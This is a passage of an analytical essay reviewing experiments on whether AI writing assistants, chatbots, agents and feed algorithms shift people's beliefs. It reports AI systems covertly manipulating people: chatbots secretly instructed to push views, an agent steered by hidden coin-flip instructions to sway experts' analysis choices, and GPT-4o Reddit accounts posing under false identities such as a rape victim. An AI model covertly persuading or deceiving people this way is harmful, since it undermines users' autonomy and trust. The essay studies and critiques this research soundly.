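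Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because writers feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

However, someone who writes with such an assistant also reads its arguments, and reading them on a page might have changed her mind just as much. Members of the same group tested this in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

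In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5 as they typed, all in favour of testing, and could insert one by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

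People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The fixed list had a weaker effect. The roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted. These people selected themselves, which normally makes such a comparison unreliable. But opponents of testing were probably the most likely to reject sentences in favour of it, which would have made the shift look smaller than it was.

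The comparison with the list shows that the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect, but the rest of the effect was not necessarily covert. Participants read the list once, before they began to write, whereas the suggestions appeared throughout and continued whatever sentence they were writing. After the two shootings discussed earlier, a fixed list of facts also had a much smaller effect than a conversation that addressed the person's own reasons, and nothing about that conversation was hidden. Relevance and timing could explain the difference in both cases.

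The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers did not measure whether the shift lasted.

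Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most said they completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman calls this "the subtlest of manipulations", though whether hidden influence counts as manipulation is a separate question. The answers about balance are hard to interpret, because if the assistant has led someone to support standardised tests, she will tend to find arguments for them reasonable, even if she thought them one-sided an hour earlier.

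The researchers expected people who knew about the slant to resist it. In the second experiment they warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately after it, but neither group shifted less than participants who were told nothing. This suggests that a label may not solve the problem, but it also counts against the covert-influence view. If the suggestions worked because people failed to see the bias, pointing it out should have reduced the shift. The result fits better with an influence that people can know about and still not undo. The evidence view also predicts this result if the suggestions contained decent arguments, since a warning does not make an argument worse. Conspiracy believers likewise changed their minds about as much when researchers told them that the AI would try to persuade them as when they did not.

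Warnings have worked elsewhere. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified simulated tissue samples by the proportion of dark and light cells, first with recommendations from a biased AI and then alone. Warning them about the AI's errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. They could check the AI's recommendations by looking at the cells again. People writing about the death penalty have nothing comparable to check, which may be why the warning did not help them.

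### How writing might persuade the writer

Psychologists knew before language models existed that getting people to write something can change what they think. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out why, but named three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something at odds with one's opinion. A writer whose essay praises standardised tests more than she does may adjust her opinion to match. Another is self-perception, in which people sometimes work out what they think from what they have done. A writer without a firm view may read her own essay and conclude that she favours the tests. The third is biased scanning, in which the AI's suggestions bring arguments for one side to mind, making them the easiest to recall when she answers the survey.

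Biased scanning best explains why beliefs shifted among people who accepted no suggestions, because it requires only that they read the suggestions. The other explanations require the slant to have reached the essay. The result does not rule those out, because people could have put the suggestions into their own words.

Whether the change was reasonable depends on which explanation is right. If a writer infers her opinion from an essay that GPT-3.5 helped to write, she treats her own sentences as evidence when they partly reflect the assistant's settings. Her having written "tests give poor children a fair chance" is weak evidence that it is true, or even that she believed it before. If biased scanning explains the change, she may have found a relevant argument she had overlooked, which is a reasonable basis for changing her mind. Her mistake would be to forget that the assistant had offered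 no arguments for the other side.

### Accurate summaries with a different emphasis

Selection can influence readers even when every statement is true. Two summaries of a strike can contain the same facts while one opens with what the workers wanted and the other with the disruption they caused. Shu, Karell and colleagues tested this sort of difference in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*.

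The 1,912 participants, who roughly matched the US population, read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that demanded better representation of ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request, and others read summaries that the researchers had asked it to give a liberal or conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave opinions on related matters, such as whether labour strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

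The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia entries and 3.57 after the neutral request to GPT-4o. The liberal version moved readers of every political leaning in a liberal direction, while the conservative version mainly moved people who were already conservative.

A tenth of a point is a small difference, and it does not by itself show that the default summaries have a liberal slant. The experiment compared them with Wikipedia entries, so the same gap would appear if GPT-4o were neutral and the entries leaned slightly conservative. The experiment does show that two accurate accounts of an event can leave people with different opinions about present-day politics. Karell suggested that such effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, but the eight-week covert chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues found little effect on political views.

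The researchers deliberately chose events that few people know about. Karell thought that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably not have changed readers' opinions, because people already have settled views on the attacks. This fits Kidd and Birhane's claim that people are easiest to influence when they know least, though someone who revises their beliefs sensibly would also learn more from a summary of an unfamiliar event. The opinions are attitudes, so readers can't be judged against a correct score.

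### Bias that people pick up from an AI

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can tell whether an AI system has made people's judgement worse. Kidd and Birhane gave the example of judges who repeatedly see higher risk scores for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical criminal histories. The judges might learn the pattern and keep applying it after the court stopped using the scores. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this kind of learning with simpler material.

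The researchers first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants classified 53 per cent as more sad. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new arrays as more sad.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the faces only weakly predict the labels people gave, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common label. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time, since the faces no longer helped predict the label and that answer would be right 53 per cent of the time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it reproduced the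 bias without enlarging it.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the AI, they had classified 49.9 per cent of arrays as more sad. In their first answers while working with it, this rose to an average of 56.3 per cent, and to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same array, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than copying the AI.

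People who instead saw other people's answers picked up no such bias, partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because people defer more to something they think is an AI. Participants who thought they were dealing with an AI switched to its answer in about 32 per cent of disagreements, whether the answers came from an AI or from people. Participants who thought they were dealing with a person switched in 17 per cent of disagreements when the answers actually came from the AI and 11 per cent when they came from people. This supports Kidd and Birhane's premise that people readily treat AI as knowledgeable.

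In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made errors of a similar size in both directions. Participants' own estimates were too high by 0.6 points at the start and by 2.7 points when they worked with the biased algorithm. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

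Glickman and Sharot then asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had equal influence on both measures the researchers used. This is a better test of awareness than asking whether an assistant seemed balanced, because the researchers could compare reported influence with measured influence.

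Pictures had a similar effect. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. They then asked 100 participants, over many trials, which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing any AI images, participants chose the white man 32 per cent of the time. They chose him more often after seeing the generated managers, but those who looked at abstract patterns instead did not.

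An AI's slant can also counter a bias people already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women, and AI recommendations strengthened or reversed their gender stereotypes depending on which way the recommendations leaned. But the researchers compared participants' choices before and during the AI's help, so some participants may have followed the recommendations without changing their beliefs.

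### Chatbots with hidden instructions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

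The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above five, and for strictness if it was below five. The lenient arguments lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.1, and the strict ones raised it from 3.2 to 4.4 among the 26 people who heard them. Two weeks later the averages were 7.0 and 4.7. The abstract says the effect grew stronger over that time, but neither average differed significantly from the one taken right after the conversation.

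A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The control cases started at about 5.4, so they had little room to show this drift. The researchers report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation.

The researchers asked participants how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing it was, but not whether it had been trying to change their views. The two chatbots got similar ratings, and the researchers inferred that participants had not been aware of the influence. The ratings don't support that inference, because a person can know that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still find it as likeable and convincing as one that chats about something else.

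Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested whether hidden leanings also influence professionals. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the important decisions. To check this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended whether the cooperative should extend or end an advisory programme for its farms.

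The task involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | The two options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield for each unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their productivity after adjusting for other differences, or compare how it changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative, or only farms enrolled in the programme |
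| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce, or equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme, or extend it to all farms |

Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they had the results, though only after the first 17 participants had started.

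Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on the first four decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the coin flip favoured it. Participants who had taken a position before the agent gave its view were 53 points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had an effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices shaped the results that the recommendation had to be based on. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

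Afterwards, participants could usually recall correctly which options they had chosen, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The last figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it looks. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the argument for that measure, and might well leave out where she heard it. If someone had asked her directly whether the agent had suggested it, she might have said yes. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

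### Whether an unnoticed influence is irrational

The main objection to the covert-influence view is that an influence is not bad just because people fail to notice it. People are often wrong about why they hold an opinion, with or without AI. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of estate agents whose valuations followed the listing price although they denied relying on it. If those valuations were poor, it was because they depended too much on the listing price, and admitting this would not have improved them. Similarly, someone who forgets that she read a good argument in a newspaper can still hold her opinion for a good reason.

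The objection holds for most of the awareness questions in these experiments, which covered whether participants thought the assistant was balanced, liked the chatbot, or mentioned the agent. We learn from the answers how well participants knew themselves, but little about whether they responded sensibly to what they read.

In discussing their results, Glickman and Sharot note that learning an AI's bias can be perfectly rational if people think the AI is better than humans at the task. Their figures for the face task partly support this. The biased network was right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for the people whose answers had trained it. Someone who deferred to the network would therefore have become slightly more accurate as well as more biased.

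The experts had grounds for trusting their agent too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Skill at writing code is poor evidence that an agent is right about whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, but the analysts could not have known that a coin toss had decided the agent's view.

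A study can answer the objection only if it shows what people were responding to, regardless of what they say about it. The moral values study cannot do this, because nobody can say which rating of the manager was correct, and the chatbot's arguments may have been good. The first co-writing experiment and the history summaries have the same limitation. They show that slanted text changed people's opinions, but it might also have changed a sensible reader's opinions.

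Anthropic's coin-flip experiment comes closer to supporting this view. Chance determined which option the agent favored, so its preference carried no information about which was better, yet it decided most of the choices. The agent's arguments were honest, so participants could reasonably have responded to those. But the participants were practitioners choosing between standard options, and they should already have known some of the arguments for each. An analyst who changes her method after hearing the best arguments for one side has probably forgotten to ask for the other side's. Herdağdelen and colleagues' results would be stronger evidence if another group had heard the arguments for both options and still followed the agent's preference.

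Researchers also told participants about the slant after they had written their essays. Anyone who had taken the suggestions as a fair sample of the arguments should then have become less confident in their new opinion, but on average participants did not. A participant who still thought the arguments were good could reasonably keep part of the shift, but keeping all of it is harder to justify.

The experiment with the moving dots is the most informative, because the researchers knew the right answer and participants had no arguments to consider. Participants shifted towards the biased algorithm as much as they improved with the accurate one, yet believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. They apparently sensed a difference between the two but didn't act on it. But they shifted about 2 points towards an algorithm whose estimates were 25 points too high. They never saw the true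 percentages, and someone who knew that her own estimates were rough might have moved that far on purpose.

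## The view that AI changes few beliefs in ordinary use

Nearly everyone in the chatbot and co-writing experiments read AI text because a researcher gave it to them. People who hold the small-effects view think this matters more than anything about the text itself. They accept that a fifteen-minute conversation with a chatbot can change someone's opinion of rent control, but they doubt that many people would have that conversation without being paid.

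Outside an experiment, AI output can change a belief only if someone comes across it and gives it attention, and other sources don't cancel out its effect. In experiments, researchers create these conditions by choosing the topic, paying people to read and reply, and usually asking them to rate their belief again before anyone has argued the other side.

The argument comes down to a simple sum:

average change in a population = share of people reached × average change among people reached

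If a conversation with a chatbot lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 2 per cent of believers ever have such a conversation, the average among all believers falls by 0.2 points. Even a chatbot that took everyone it reached from 100 to 0 would lower the average by only 2 points.

### Evidence from campaigns and forums

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that AI systems can already persuade people who are listening, and that the hard part is "getting hold of someone's attention". Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating a conversation costs very little, so most of that money presumably goes on reaching people, which AI has not made much cheaper.

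In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts laboratory results such as those of Hackenburg and colleagues but calls what they measure "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have volunteered their attention, trust the chatbot by default, and may not hold their views very strongly.

Tadepalli then looks for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand people targeted. These figures support the exposure argument well, because they show how few people take part when nobody pays them, but they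 don't measure whether the chatbot persuaded those who did.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90 per cent of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error would hide a one-point effect. AI-generated advertisements also can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can.

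Foreign propaganda made with AI has been no more effective. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, described five campaigns in its first report on covert campaigns that used the model. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operators got no replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write some.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. The experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch writes, "I place more credence in my gestalt impression of real-world effects". That impression is weak evidence, because an observer would probably have the same one whether or not AI systems were shifting beliefs without people noticing.

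Linch also describes a case outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of human users. Some used false identities, including one that posed as a rape victim, which may have made them more persuasive. The exposure argument can explain this success too. People who post on the forum have asked for counterarguments and read the replies, so the accounts already had an audience, though they competed with other users for it.

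### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test of the exposure argument. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform built to resemble commercial ones, with web search, voice and a phone version. They could also import the preferences their usual chatbot had stored. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

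The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks. A covert group of 1,422 got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

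Under its secret instructions, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening.

The chatbot had few openings to mention basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the covert group. The researchers had expected to reach nearly everyone, so they added a daily economics story and some suggested questions about money to every participant's home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

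Attitudes in the covert group moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. In comparison, the single open conversation had an effect of 0.36. On the yes-or-no version of one question, the covert chatbot's estimated effect was 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it may well have had no effect.

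### How much of the gap exposure explains

The average of 0.034 includes the 40 per cent of people who never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the effect on everyone else is easy to recover:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations per person exposed

That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. If low exposure explained the whole difference, people who saw a mention would have moved by about 0.36, and the group average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or 0.22. Low exposure therefore reduced the effect by 40 per cent, and something else cut the remainder to about a sixth.

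This calculation is right only if the secret instructions could affect people solely through mentions of basic income. That is plausible, since someone who never saw the subject mentioned had nothing to respond to. But the instructions might also have influenced the chatbot's answers about wages or automation, even when it didn't mention basic income. If those answers changed anyone's attitude, 0.06 is too high an estimate for the mentions alone.

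Velez and colleagues repeated the calculation more strictly, counting only people to whom the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side and excluding those who saw a hedged or neutral mention. The instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. This version also assumes that hedged mentions had no effect. Even the top of its confidence interval, 0.136, is well below 0.36.

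In a separate test, the same two models moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation, so the weak effect was not due to weak models. The covert chatbot was told not to dwell on basic income, and its sentences on the subject came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. The evidence view predicts a small effect from so little text, because two sentences contain few arguments and do not address the reader's own reasons.

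Timing may also explain part of the gap, because participants in the open conversation rated basic income straight afterwards, while those in the covert group might have last seen it mentioned weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect per person exposed was 0.14. This figure is only a rough guide because these people were not a random subset, but it suggests that forgetting accounts for some of the gap. Politeness may account for some too, since participants in the open conversation knew which view the chatbot was promoting.

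Velez and colleagues report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion, but their experiment was too small to detect the difference they should have expected. The result is therefore little evidence that exposure is not the main problem. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the first group moved no further. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations for a shift of 0.034, so one extra conversation should add only about 0.03.

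The result fits poorly with the covert-influence view. If people are easiest to persuade when they do not notice, the hidden chatbot should have had more effect per word than the open one, whose aim was obvious. It had less, with about a quarter of the words and about a sixth of the effect. It also did not stay entirely hidden, because the covert group rated the platform slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each question. The covert group was also slightly less willing to keep using the platform.

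A determined company could do more than this chatbot did. The researchers tested one issue and used another model to look for mentions that seemed forced. When it found one in the last paragraph of a reply, the platform deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model to persuade, or could steer its web searches towards sources on one side. A slant spread over hundreds of topics might change a person's general outlook without changing any single attitude much, though outside auditors would have more chances to spot it.

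Other choices made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work. They paid participants for ten conversations a week, and nearly half of the exposed participants first saw basic income mentioned only after the researchers added the prompts about money. Abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations, so a similar chatbot would have had almost no chances to raise it, and it would also have faced much firmer opinions.

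### Feeds that choose what people see

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the influence of AI systems that control what a platform recommends. A feed can show users topics they never raised. In an experiment on the social network X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them on politics or social issues. If lack of exposure were the only obstacle to changing opinions, feeds should change them a great deal.

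In the best-known experiments, run during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to switch some users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. The switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that video recommendations lead people to ever more partisan material. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube, varied how partisan its recommendations were, and let nearly 9,000 people choose what to watch across four experiments. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.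 More partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise their attitudes.

Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 people install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model picked out posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it.

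| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off | Up to three months | None detected on polarisation or political attitudes |
| Liu and colleagues | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes on average | None detected on polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | Seven days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
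| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | Seven days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off | Seven weeks | None detected on political attitudes |

The degrees in the table come from a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues point out that 2 degrees is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled in three years. 74 per cent of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they had little reason to give the answers the researchers wanted. But these are feelings about people, and someone can feel colder towards Republicans without changing any of her factual beliefs.

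Gauthier and colleagues measured outcomes that are closer to beliefs. Some people who had been using the chronological feed were switched to the ranked one. Of these, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, for reasons such as being contrary to the rule of law, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine also rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

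### Why the feed experiments disagree

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect because switching off a ranking algorithm doesn't undo what it has already done. X's algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some of them started to follow those accounts. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, participants would have seen about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts on the chronological feed than other participants would have. Someone who switches the ranking off keeps the accounts it led her to follow, so her feed may not change much in ways that affect her beliefs. This could apply to Facebook, where most users had been reading a ranked feed for years by 2020.

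This fits the data well, but it rests on a comparison that the researchers did not randomise. They assigned feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original settings themselves, and only 24 per cent had chosen the chronological feed. Those people were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to allow for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who turn off an algorithm may still react to it differently. This group, in which the ranking had an effect, was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people.

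The experiments also differed in what they changed. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes nearly everything in it. On X, the ranked feed showed more posts from political activists, more entertainment, and far fewer posts from news outlets. Some of these changes may push opinions in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they expected to matter, which made an effect easier to find.

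Results also depend on what researchers measure. The ranked feed on X changed views on current events and policy priorities but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility to the other side. Americans have usually chosen a party long before a study begins, but they have more to learn about a new investigation or a distant war. An experiment that measures only polarisation can therefore miss a change in what people believe about the news.

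The YouTube experiments lasted minutes, and few people change their political outlook after one evening of videos. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size. The effects on X were close to that limit. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the confidence interval for the warmer feelings runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so a slightly smaller study could have reported no effect.

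The feed results, like the arithmetic for the covert chatbot, show that exposure only partly explains how much opinions change. People saw dozens of political posts a day, and their opinions still changed only slightly. But the effect on X was more than three times that of the covert chatbot, and it came from an ordinary product working as its owner intended, which counts against the view that AI changes almost no opinions in ordinary use.

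### Small effects on many people

Critics of the small-effects view reply that a small average effect can still change many people's minds. If a chatbot had 50 million adult users and moved 1 per cent of them from opposing a policy to supporting it, half a million people would change sides. Velez and colleagues agree that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election.

But the effects add up like this only if they all push beliefs in the same direction. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income towards each other. A company with an agenda would push everybody in one direction, and its success would depend on who was easier to move. In this experiment, opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, probably in part because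 arguments in favour were easier for the models to slip into the conversation.

If several companies used AI to promote different agendas, their influence would partly cancel out, as it does between rival election campaigns. Shared errors are more worrying because they would not cancel out. If the leading models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, they would all push their users the same way without anyone planning it.

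An effect that matters for a population may be trivial for each person in it. A shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale doesn't make anyone's view of basic income noticeably less rational. Someone can worry about what such a shift does to elections and institutions while accepting that AI barely changes any individual's view of the policy.

### People who ask for advice

People sometimes seek out the messages that could persuade them, which the exposure argument doesn't account for. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate would lower her rent will see the answer and pay attention to it because she asked for it. The more people do this, the more ordinary use will resemble the experiments.

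So far, few conversations with AI are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations concerned the midterms, fewer than one for every two participants over eight weeks.

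Political use is more common than its share of conversations suggests, because people talk to chatbots so often. Anthropic's broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75 per cent of conversations. At that rate, someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week would discuss such a subject more than twice a month. In practice, these conversations will be concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues note that these people are usually the hardest to persuade.

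The evidence for the small-effects view concerns elections, parties and basic income, subjects on which people hear from many sources and often have a side already. Most questions that people ask a chatbot aren't like that. When Anna asks when her bridge was built, she has no belief about the date yet, and no other source is giving her a different date. If she accepts the answer, an ordinary use of AI has changed what she believes. None of the field experiments counted changes of this kind, so the view is much better supported as a claim about political persuasion than as a claim about belief in general.

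### Slow change

Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people can use AI habitually for much longer. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers have focused on single sessions, and that persuasion is harder to detect when it happens gradually over many sessions. Chatbots that remember their users and adapt to them could become more persuasive over time. Mitchell and colleagues call for longer studies but do not estimate how large the cumulative change in belief would be.

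The covert chatbot study gives some evidence that effects do not build up over time. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income every week. The covert group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the effect showed no clear sign of growing. But two-thirds of the group had seen no mention of basic income in the first five weeks, so there was little exposure to accumulate.

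Whether small effects build up depends on how quickly each one fades. In the side experiment on social media, the effect of the chatbot's favourable account fell by about 40 per cent in three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. Suppose the effect of every mention of basic income fades at the rate seen in those first three weeks. At the covert chatbot's pace of 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, the combined effect would level off at slightly less than the immediate effect of one mention. With a persuasive conversation every week, it would level off at about six times that effect. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the tenth repetition of an argument is as persuasive as the first.

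In the side experiment, the effect on one belief faded less than the effect on related attitudes. Participants who had heard the favourable account were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. Eight weeks later, that difference was still more than half its original size, while the overall effect had shrunk to about a third. This was only one of five items, and the difference was also no longer statistically significant by then. But it is the item closest to a plain factual claim, and people may have less reason to revisit what they think scientists say than how they feel about an app they use every day.

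Feeds have a clearer way of making change last, since an account that someone follows in July is still posting in September. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen for engagement made users feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading them. Feeds can also change what people write, which the paper points out as a limit of the experiments by Guess and colleagues. If ranking rewards hostile posts, people will write more of them. Everyone on the platform will then read them, including the users whom the researchers moved to a chronological feed, so comparing those users with the ones who kept the ranked feed cannot detect this effect.

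## Whether people weigh AI advice by its reliability

People can't check most of what an AI system produces, so its influence depends largely on how reliable they think it is. Someone who treats AI output as evidence weighs it by its accuracy. If a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, its yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a second chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9. A person who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the answer is yes should therefore go to 60 per cent after a yes from the first chatbot, or to 90 per cent after a yes from the second.

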